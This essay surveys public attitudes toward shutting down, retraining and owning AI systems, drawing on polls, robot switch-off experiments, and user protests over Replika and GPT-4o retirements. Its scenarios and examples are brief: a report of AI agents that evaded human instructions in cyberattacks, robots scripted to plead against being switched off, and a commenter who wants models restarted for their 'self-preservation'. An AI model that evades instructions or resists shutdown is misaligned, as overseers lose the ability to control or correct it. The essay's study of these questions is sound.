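Ohio House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It would also prevent an AI from marrying, serving as a company's director or officer, or holding any kind of property. The people and companies behind a system, including its owners and users, would be responsible for harm it causes.

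The Ohio bill would declare AI nonsentient by law, although most Americans expect AI with subjective experience to exist someday. In the 2024 survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that it will never exist was 25%. Under the bill, an Ohio court would have to treat an AI system as nonsentient even if scientists had come to believe otherwise.

The ban on AI holding property bears on the idea that an autonomous being owns itself, because an AI that can't own anything can't legally own itself. People could still feel that a sufficiently independent machine belongs to nobody else, but a developer in Ohio could reply that the machine has no legal claim to compete with the developer's.

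## Surveys on shutdown, alteration and human control

Pollsters have hardly ever asked whether a company may shut down, retrain or delete its AI system. The closest questions are about a robot's right not to be terminated, the morality of shutting down a conscious AI, and keeping AI under human control. The answers are hard to interpret because people can support a shutdown for different reasons.

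### Reasons to accept a shutdown

Suppose a company shuts down an AI agent it built to run a city's car parks, and three residents approve. Joan thinks the company has the right to stop the agent, just as a factory's owner has the right to close the factory. Derek has read that the agent was breaking into other computers, and he would want it shut down no matter who owned it. Helen thinks the agent has no feelings or interests, so switching it off can't wrong it.

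They would disagree if the facts changed. If the company wanted to keep the agent running after the break-ins, Derek would want the government to step in, while Joan might say the decision was still the company's. If the agent had done nothing wrong, Derek would have no reason to want it shut down. Helen's belief that the agent has no interests removes an objection to the shutdown but doesn't give anyone permission to carry it out, just as a stranger isn't allowed to smash someone's kettle even though it has no interests.

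Danger can also be a reason to override an owner. A health inspector can order a restaurant to destroy contaminated meat even though the restaurant owns it. Derek could likewise agree that the company owns the agent and still want officials to shut the agent down over the company's protests. His view would resemble that of the participants who gave an inventor fewer rights over her creature after it drowned a dog.

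### A right not to be terminated

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey in which 200 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how strongly they favoured or opposed 20 rights for robots, on a seven-point scale. Most of the rights came from human-rights documents and a draft declaration of animal rights, reworded to suit machines. The right to own property comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The animal declaration's language about reproduction became a right for robots to "copy and duplicate themselves", and its language about killing became a right "not to be terminated indefinitely".

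The researchers added "indefinitely" to meet an objection that cutting a robot's power can't be murder, because its "personality" resumes when the power comes back. They meant the item to cover permanent shutdown or deletion, not switching a robot off overnight. Some participants may have taken "indefinitely" to mean "until further notice", which would describe the shutdown of a retired model that its developer might bring back.

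De Graaf and colleagues reported average support for groups of rights, not for each right. They formed the groups using factor analysis, which puts together items that people tend to answer alike. Termination, copying and property fell into a group of 13 "sociopolitical" rights, along with voting and fair wages. This group averaged 3.43, slightly on the side of opposition. The average was 5.11 for a group of five "computing" rights: access to energy, updates and maintenance, developing new abilities, processing data, and not being abused.

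We therefore can't say how many people supported a right not to be terminated. Answers about termination were also less closely related to the rest of the sociopolitical group than answers about property or copying, so the group average is a particularly rough guide to them.

Participants also disagreed strongly around the average. The researchers grouped participants with similar views into four clusters. A cluster of 25 people, in which those under 30 were overrepresented, gave sociopolitical rights an average of 5.65. A cluster of 32, in which people aged 55 and over were overrepresented, gave them 1.36. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the researchers used these same answers to form the clusters.

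It seems odd that a right not to be abused is grouped with energy and updates, while a right not to be terminated is grouped with voting. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought of abusing a robot as damaging someone else's property. If so, some of the support for protecting robots from abuse is support for ownership, and those participants may not object to an owner switching off her own robot. The researchers didn't test this idea, and some participants may simply have disliked cruelty. Still, the possibility is a reason not to read every "right" on the list as a limit on the owner. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have seen energy and updates as things a robot needs to work rather than as rights.

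### Which reasons people found convincing

The same participants rated 21 possible reasons for giving robots rights. On average, they found "compassion" reasons, such as the ability to feel pain or have a conscience, more convincing (4.76) than "cognition" reasons, such as language, memory and learning (3.64). Super-intelligence was among the cognition reasons, so making a system cleverer may do little to persuade people that it has rights.

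The ability to make decisions and act independently fell into the compassion group, although the researchers describe it as unrelated to the other reasons there. People persuaded by a robot's feelings tended to be persuaded by its independence too. Similarly, in the Corion experiments, people who read that a machine was autonomous also assumed that it could feel. We can't tell how convincing independence was by itself, because the researchers again published only an average for the group.

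Participants rated these as reasons for giving robots rights in general. A person could think pain is an excellent reason to ban cruelty to robots but no reason to ban terminating them, especially if termination is painless.

De Graaf and colleagues later added 97 participants from Europe and 142 from Asia to the original 200, and reported the results in a longer article, also called *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*. The averages changed little, to 3.47 for sociopolitical rights and 5.02 for rights related to a robot's technical needs. The right not to be terminated again fell into the same group as the rights to vote and own property. Americans were overrepresented in the cluster most willing to grant rights, and Europeans in the least willing cluster, but the researchers think it is too early to attribute this to culture.

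### Shutting down a conscious AI

In a survey from a course on the ethics of AI, 65 students at Vanderbilt University were asked more directly about shutdown. Vanderbilt Libraries host the course's student projects online. The survey is undated but may well be from around May 2019, when the university published other writing by students on the course. At that time, most people had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

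| Statement | Agree | Undecided or no opinion | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is immoral to compel a conscious AI to work against its will | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| It is immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| A demonstrably conscious AI should have the same rights as humans | 23% | 23% | 54% |

The statement about shutdown is unusually well designed to separate people's reasons. It describes an AI that is conscious and not hostile, so Derek couldn't appeal to danger, and Helen would find it hard to say that the AI has no interests. Half of the students still denied that shutting it down is immoral.

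Some students may have thought that an AI's owner is entitled to stop it, although the survey doesn't mention an owner. Others may have imagined a painless shutdown that could be reversed the next day. The statement about shutdown also doesn't specify whether the AI minds, while the one about work describes an unwilling AI. Some students may also have found the scenario hard to take seriously, since only 41% agreed that it is possible to program an AI with consciousness.

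At least 19% of the students thought that forcing a conscious AI to work is immoral but did not agree that shutting one down is. Many people similarly object to a farmer who works a donkey to exhaustion but not to a vet who puts it down painlessly.

A sample this small is weak evidence of public opinion. Even if the students had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, and students at one selective American university differ from the public in age, education and politics. Only seven respondents described themselves as conservative. The survey is useful mainly as a source of questions for a national poll.

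### Training an AI to obey

Another small study, Brandt's *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked students about ownership itself. The 102 American college students watched scenes from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. The main character is a digital copy of a person's mind, meant to serve that person as a household assistant. One group watched only the scene in which the copy discovers what it is. A second group also watched its training, in which weeks of sensory deprivation teach it to obey. A third group watched both scenes and then saw the copy running its owner's home.

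The students slightly disagreed that "humans should be able to own True AI" (Brandt's term for sentient AI), with a mean of 3.10 on a six-point scale. They agreed that such an AI deserves not to be treated cruelly, with a mean of 4.50.

Students who saw all three scenes were more concerned about the copy than those who saw only the first, but the two groups' views on ownership and cruelty didn't differ significantly. Watching someone break the AI's will seems to have made students feel sorrier for it without making them less likely to think it could be owned. This fits the 2016 finding that a being's emotions don't affect judgements about who owns it.

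Each group had only about 34 students, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The copy was a human mind in every version, so some students may have decided that nobody could own it before they saw how its trainer treated it.

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether a developer may delete an AI model, retrain it against its stated wishes or change its values. The AIMS item on reprogramming AI without its consent comes closest, but it assumes that the AI is sentient.

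A good survey question about retraining would have to specify the change. One company might retrain a medical chatbot to stop it recommending dangerous doses, while another might retrain a companion chatbot to make lonely users spend more. Joan could accept both because each company is altering its own product. Derek would support the first and probably oppose the second. If a poll asked only whether companies may "retrain their AI systems", people's answers would depend on which change they imagined.

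### Keeping AI under human control

Large national polls have asked about control much more broadly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. The results appeared in October 2026, after some leading AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents that seemed to evade human instructions.

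Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) says in its headline that eight in ten want AI "kept under human control", but respondents rated how important this is as a task for the government. A libertarian who wants companies to control their own AI systems might have rated it low, and someone who distrusts AI companies might have rated it high.

Joan, Derek and Helen could all have answered "extremely important" for different reasons, and the poll would not show the difference. Joan would count a company's control over its own agent as human control, and might want the government to protect that control from hackers. Derek would be thinking of agents that attack other people's computers. Helen sees AI as a tool that a person has to operate.

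Respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than of AI escaping human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said the poll showed that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. A developer's ability to shut down a system offers little protection if the developer is the one misusing it.

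Control can also mean people's control over their own lives. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. A teacher who worries that her pupils can no longer write an essay by themselves might call human control extremely important but have no view on whether a company may delete a model.

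Importance ratings also don't show what people would give up to keep control. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers scored about as highly as keeping control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters have to choose, they lean towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. Someone who rates control as extremely important may still oppose a shutdown that would eliminate their job.

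### Pausing and slowing development

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. Blaze News (2026) reported in *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* that 48% thought AI development should pause to reduce the risks, 31% thought it should continue and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right.

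Slowing AI development may be more popular than pausing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with support for a pause, since a pause is temporary and someone who wants slower progress might accept one.

Pausing AI development is different from shutting down an AI system. A pause would stop companies from building more capable models, but existing models could keep answering questions and writing code. Someone could want a pause and still be furious if the developer switched off the chatbot she relies on at work. Another person might want one dangerous agent destroyed immediately but see no reason to pause the rest of the industry.

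Supporters of a pause have different fears. In the ABC News poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone worried mainly about jobs may want a pause even if every AI system reliably obeys its owner.

People were uneasy about the pace of AI well before the summer, so these views can't simply be attributed to the year's incidents with AI agents. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. They give no sign of a sharp rise, though the incidents may have changed what people worry about without changing how many think AI is moving too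 fast.

### Overriding the developer

Polls about regulation bear more directly on who should decide. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone between October 7 and 15. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, thought the US government should do more to regulate the use of AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. One voter, a nurse who works with health data, told the newspaper that companies left to regulate themselves mostly do so in their own interest.

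In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Evidently, most Americans don't think that building an AI system entitles a company to run it without outside checks.

People who support regulating AI may still accept that a company owns its system, just as car owners accept speed limits and safety inspections without doubting that their cars belong to them. They may also oppose compulsory shutdown. For example, a voter may want the government to set testing rules but think it would go too far by ordering a company to erase a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

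Pollsters could separate these views by describing a particular shutdown and changing who carries it out and why. Joan's, Derek's and Helen's reasons lead to different answers:

| Case | "It is the developer's to stop" | "It is dangerous" | "It has no interests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer stops a harmless agent to save money | Supports the shutdown | Gives no reason for it | Removes an objection |
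| The government stops a dangerous agent and the developer protests | Counts against it | Supports it | Removes an objection |
| A hacker stops a harmless agent that belongs to someone else | Counts against it | Gives no reason for it | Removes an objection |
| A developer stops a harmless agent that can feel | Supports the shutdown | Gives no reason for it | Doesn't apply |

The case where the government overrules the developer would show whether people think danger outweighs ownership. The harmless agent that can feel would be a harder test of ownership, because neither danger nor a lack of interests could justify the shutdown. The Vanderbilt students considered a similar case, but their survey didn't specify who was shutting the AI down or whether that party owned it.

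## Laboratory studies of switching off a robot

Survey respondents can approve of a shutdown without having to carry it out. In several laboratory experiments, people sat within reach of the off switch of a robot that pleaded to stay on. Most switched it off, though some took a while.

In the best-known experiments, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, and its protests were scripted, so it had less of a will than it seemed to.

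### A dial that erases a personality

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) paired people with iCat, a tabletop robot whose face can look happy, angry or sad. Each person played Mastermind with the robot for eight minutes, trying to work out a hidden combination of colours. The robot suggested clever moves to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

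The instructions had warned participants that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to plead. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech until it fell silent. Turning the dial back sped the speech up again. Nobody pressed participants to continue, and they could have left the robot on.

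All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. Those who had played with the clever, agreeable robot took an average of 34.5 seconds, compared with 11.8 seconds for the robot that was neither. The averages for the other two versions were 15.3 seconds (clever but disagreeable) and 17.7 seconds (agreeable but poor at the game).

Bartneck and colleagues advise treating these results with great care. They had to drop 11 of their 49 participants, mostly because a software error gave the first seven the same puzzle repeatedly. That left groups of eight or 11 people, so a few slow participants could have produced much of the difference in the averages.

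They interpret hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive, since switching it off wouldn't matter otherwise. But none of their reported ratings directly measured how alive it seemed. They also timed hesitation from the experimenter's order, so anyone who listened to the robot's pleas before acting counted as hesitating. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, which suggests that few people wavered once they had started.

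Participants enjoyed playing with the clever robot less than with the one that played poorly, yet they took longer to switch the clever one off. This is evidence against the idea that they hesitated only because they were sorry to end an enjoyable game.

### Free to leave it on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) made the choice more explicit in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of them and was businesslike with the rest.

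A voice over a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this possibility before. With about half of the participants, the robot begged them not to, saying it was scared that it would stay dark.

When the robot made a single scripted protest, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with one of 42 when it didn't protest. The other 30 who heard the protest tried to switch the robot off. The robot's earlier manner did not significantly affect the decision.

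It did affect how long people waited. The average times below exclude people who never tried to switch the robot off, and timing started only after the robot had finished objecting.

| Robot's earlier manner | No protest | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Businesslike | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to wait longest when a chatty robot protested. They suggest that the businesslike robot's protest clashed with people's earlier impression of it, and that people needed time to make sense of this.

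### What hesitation shows

Horstmann and colleagues found that participants liked the chatty robot more but did not hesitate longest before switching it off. Participants who liked the robot more felt more stressed afterwards, but there was no sign that liking it made them slower. This suggests that hesitation did not measure sympathy, since someone can evidently feel bad about switching off a robot and still do it quickly.

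Surprise explains the long waits better. It is less convincing as a reason for leaving the robot on, because participants had a couple of minutes alone with it to get over their surprise. Of the 14 people who left it on, only one mentioned being surprised. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three pointed out that the choice was theirs, two wondered whether the robot would carry on interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. (Some gave more than one reason.)

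Feeling sorry for a robot is different from respecting its wishes. Someone who feels sorry for it should be willing to switch it off once it no longer seems afraid, while someone who respects its wishes should leave it on even if it asks calmly and gives no reason. The robot's line expressed both a wish and a fear, so the experiment can't separate sympathy from respect. A useful follow-up would compare a robot that calmly asks to stay on with one that sounds frightened but tells the participant to go ahead.

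The difference matters for ownership because respecting a machine's wishes is closer to the idea that it belongs to itself. Horstmann and colleagues think people took the protest as a sign of autonomy, but they don't report asking participants how autonomous the robot seemed.

Some of the delay may be politeness. Horstmann and colleagues draw on the theory that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. Ignoring a plea from someone in the room is rude, so a participant may wait a moment out of habit, even with no doubt about what to do.

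Hesitation also depends on people's attitudes towards robots. Those with strongly negative attitudes took about the same time to switch a robot off whether or not it protested. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes were more likely to grant a robot's request not to be turned off.

Neither switching off a robot nor hesitating to do so clearly shows whether a person approves. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which people gave a robot electric shocks for its mistakes. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although many seemed uncomfortable. In the corresponding experiment with a human victim, 40% did. In another experiment they describe, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled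 or laughed while doing it, which could have been from nerves or enjoyment.

Some participants heard even the loudspeaker's "if you would like to" as an order. Ratings across all participants averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice) and varied widely.

### Dying and falling asleep

People can see a robot's shutdown as a kind of death even when the robot doesn't protest or have a face. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were following their work. The students then pressed a button to turn the arm off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, while for the rest, the arm first folded slowly in on itself.

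Most students who saw the motors cut out described the arm as dying, while most who saw it fold up said it had gone to sleep. The folding arm also seemed more likeable, intelligent and alive. Since the button did the same job in both cases, a manufacturer could presumably make people more comfortable with switching off its robots just by changing how the robots move.

In the earlier experiments, Bartneck and colleagues told every participant that the shutdown was permanent, and Horstmann and colleagues did not mention erasing anything in their announcement. Neither study compared a permanent shutdown with a temporary one, so we don't know how much of people's hesitation comes from believing they are destroying something.

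Experiments in which people delete or reset a chatbot are hard to find. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes fairly close. Its participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell message and received a reply. They rated their reactions, including how curious they were about what the chatbot would say next. Curiosity could delay a shutdown too, as it may have for the two people who wondered whether Nao would keep interacting. But leaving a conversation doesn't change or erase the chatbot, so reluctance to say goodbye is weak evidence of reluctance to delete it.

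### Robovie and the closet

In this kind of experiment, the best evidence on ownership comes from children, who watched someone else deal with the robot. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children aged nine, 12 and 15 to a humanoid robot called Robovie. The children met it in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, so they had grown up without voice assistants such as Siri. Robovie showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug, which 94% gave.

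An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter replied that it was just a robot and led it away by the arm.

Only about 3% of the children said more than a word or two while this was happening. In an interview straight afterwards, though, 54% said it wasn't all right to put Robovie in the closet. Nearly all (98%) would have objected to putting a person there, and none would have objected to a broom. Their silence is easy to understand, since few children would argue with an adult stranger in a laboratory. That so many stayed silent but objected later is a good reason not to treat compliance as agreement in the adult experiments either.

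Kahn and colleagues also asked whether a person could own or sell Robovie. In another set of questions, the children imagined that aliens had come to an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. The aliens put Robovie to work as a maid and later sold it or crushed it for scrap.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
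| A person can't own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Not all right for aliens to sell Robovie | 70% | 73% | 47% | 63% |
| Not all right for aliens to crush Robovie | 87% | 93% | 57% | 79% |

At least four in ten children objected to putting Robovie in the closet but did not deny that a person could own it. This is the clearest sign so far that people can think of a machine as property and still object to what someone does with it.

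Only 11% of the children said that a person can't sell Robovie, but 63% objected when aliens sold it. One likely reason for the difference is the wording. "Can a person sell Robovie?" sounds like a question about what is possible or legal, and in 2007 the obvious answer was yes, because people bought and sold robots, whereas "Is it all right?" is a moral question. The aliens had also taken Robovie, so some children may have objected to the theft. Or perhaps the maid's work reminded them of slavery.

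The children's answers about ownership don't really test the autonomy theory, because there was no version of Robovie that went into the closet without objecting. The 2016 ownership experiments, by contrast, compared two versions of a robot. The answers seem to conflict with the theory because few children said that nobody could own Robovie, even though it resisted an instruction and 81% of them rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it. But Robovie was also shut in the closet despite its objections, which may have made it seem more owned, as cages did for animals.

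The children may have been playing along. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, partly because the children kept to their views throughout a 50-minute interview, even when challenged. They also cite a later study in which Rachel Severson asked children directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who credited it with social and moral qualities said they weren't pretending.

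### Mistreating a robot by treating it as property

Adults can also imagine a robot as a victim of what owners do. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, analysed 1,395 short stories by 465 people about humans treating a robot well or badly. "Moral patiency" means being something that others can wrong or benefit. Each writer had seen a video of a robot called Ray, which was human-like, spider-like or plainly mechanical.

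In some stories of bad treatment, people use Ray as a mere tool or strip it for parts to sell to a junkyard. One writer described harm that would breach the robot's warranty, which is an odd way to describe a wrong done to Ray, because a warranty protects the buyer. In one story of good treatment, someone petitions for laws to protect robots from exploitation.

The stories don't show how many people hold these views, because the instructions told each writer what kind of good or bad treatment to describe. They do show that the meaning of a shutdown depends on the situation. In stories about harm, people disabled Ray out of cruelty or for convenience, while in stories about defying a robot in authority, they disabled it to resist its power.

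Ray's appearance made little difference to how much the stories treated it as something that people could wrong. But Banks found that the idea of designing robots to be free came up most often for the human-like version. Together with the students' reactions to the robotic arm, the small effect of appearance suggests that the findings about iCat and Nao don't depend entirely on their friendly faces.

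### Whose robot is it?

The laboratory experiments can't show whether people think an owner has the right to stop her robot, because none varied who owned the robot. Participants would have assumed that it belonged to the laboratory, whose staff gave the order, offered the choice or led the robot away. Bartneck and colleagues write that people who see a robot as a machine should be willing to switch it off if its owner agrees, while those who see it as alive may hesitate even then. But all their participants had the laboratory's permission, so the experiment couldn't show what difference permission makes.

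The laboratory's ownership of the robot could make people more or less willing to switch it off. Some participants might turn the dial because they think researchers may do as they like with their own equipment, while others might leave the robot on because it looks expensive and isn't theirs to break. One participant who left Nao on said she wasn't sure how to operate it and didn't want to do anything wrong. She might have been less cautious with her own robot.

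People can also hesitate without doubting the owner's rights. A tree surgeon may hesitate before felling a healthy old oak, even though he knows it belongs to his client. Conversely, a participant who switches a robot off at once may think the laboratory is wrong to ask but not want to object openly.

A better experiment would use the same robot throughout and vary only its owner. Some participants could win the robot as a prize before the session. Others would learn that it belongs to the laboratory, or to a stranger who hasn't agreed to a shutdown. Using a robot that families can buy would make the prize believable. Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, used a commercially available robot in a study where children saw a person harm it.

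If people care about the owner's rights, they should be more willing to switch off their own robot than the stranger's, even when neither robot speaks. The researchers could then have some of the robots protest. If winners still switched theirs off but said afterwards that the decision should have been the robot's, this would be better evidence for self-ownership than how long they took to do it.

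## Public reactions when companies changed or retired AI models

Users of commercial chatbots have sometimes talked to one for years before its developer changed or withdrew it, whereas people who switched off a robot in a laboratory had usually known it for only a few minutes. These users' complaints show what people object to when a company uses its power over an AI product they care about. Someone could make most of these complaints and still accept that the company owns the model.

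### Replika's companions

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion to talk to. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could make their companion a romantic partner and exchange sexual messages with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions.

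On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". According to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, the company issued no statement to prepare users for the change.

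The Decoder reports that Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, defended the change by saying the company couldn't yet see how to keep the app unfiltered and also make it "really safe for everyone".

*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes one of the users affected, a leatherworker called Travis Butterworth. He had spent three years with a companion named Lily Rose and had chosen her pink hair and face tattoo. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version. Butterworth told Tong that it felt "wonderful to have her back". Newer users didn't get this option, and Kuyda said the company would build a separate app for romantic relationships.

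De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 a day before the change to 374 a day after it. Positive and negative posts had been about equally common, but afterwards there were 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so users were probably reacting to this particular change and not to updates in general.

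### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying users. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

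Users could select GPT-4o again, but ChatGPT didn't always use it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving 15 days' notice, which customers who relied on the model for their daily work might have found short. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred its conversational style. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

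OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it apparently saw some of the attachment behind the protest as a safety flaw in the old model.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers could use it inside chatbots they had customised until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still get a November 2024 version in August 2026, so OpenAI had not deleted every version. OpenAI gave longer notice for some later retirements. On May 28, 2026, it gave users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*. It is unclear whether the protest influenced this.

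### Anthropic's retired models

In November 2025, before it had faced a comparable protest about a retired model, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of models it retires. It also promised to interview each model at retirement and keep a report of the interview.

Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process*, quotes Anthropic's summary that the model expressed "generally neutral sentiments". The model also asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Since Anthropic trained the model, these answers are weak evidence of what it wanted, if it wanted anything.

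According to The Decoder, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users and arranged for it to publish weekly essays in an online newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic reviews the essays but doesn't edit them. Its stated reasons for this treatment were user demand, safety, and uncertainty about whether AI models have moral status.

Anthropic continues to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available rise roughly in line with their number, according to a company explanation quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Storing weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic called its commitment to store them "a small and low-cost first step".

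Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had done too little or too much. Haggstrom writes that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments but wanted more. One commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models occasionally to satisfy their "self-preservation". Kellogg noted that Anthropic still wasn't publishing its weights, while The Decoder complained in a headline that the company "can't stop humanizing" its models. These are a few individuals' opinions, so we know much less about how users reacted to Anthropic's commitments than to the other two episodes.

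### What the GPT-4o protesters asked for

Two studies examined the #keep4o posts in detail. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post using ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Most posts fell into none of the ten categories.

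*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 27,560 made a specific demand. The table shows how common each demand was among those posts. Each post could contain up to three demands.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
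|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, listen or take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying its users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or let users run it themselves | 4% |
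| Pay compensation or offer another concrete remedy | 1% |

Differences of a few points here mean little. Wu had so far checked the reliability of the coding only for the reasons people gave for keeping the model, using a sample of 200 posts, and had not yet checked it for their demands.

In nearly all of these demands, users ask OpenAI to explain, delay or reverse a decision, but don't deny that it has the power to make it. Releasing the weights would be a more serious loss for the company because it could no longer withdraw the model. But even users who ask for this may be assuming that the model is OpenAI's to give away.

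A right to keep using the model would limit the owner more. Many countries restrict a landlord's power to evict a tenant who pays the rent, even though the landlord still owns the flat. Some protesters who wanted a choice of model may have had similar protection in mind.

Wu's category for rights and welfare also includes claims based on "co-creation", the idea that users helped make something valuable with the model. This resembles Locke's argument that people can come to own things through their labour. A user who spent a year developing a character with GPT-4o might feel that she owns part of the result. Wu doesn't report how many posts made this argument, but it is one of the few that could compete with the developer's claim.

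### The customer who paid

One protester quoted by Lai wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." This is an ordinary consumer complaint, and it doesn't depend on a claim to own the model. A gym member can likewise demand her money back when the gym closes its pool.

The same objection was prominent among Replika users. In the posts that De Freitas and colleagues studied, mentions of "refund" rose from three before the change to 321 afterwards. Users also said that Replika's advertisements had promised the sexual content it later removed, and they collected copies as proof. Some subscribers reported getting their money back.

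In contrast, GPT-4o protesters rarely demanded compensation. Perhaps Replika's subscribers felt that they had paid for a particular feature and lost it, whereas ChatGPT's subscribers still had a working product and mainly wanted the old model back.

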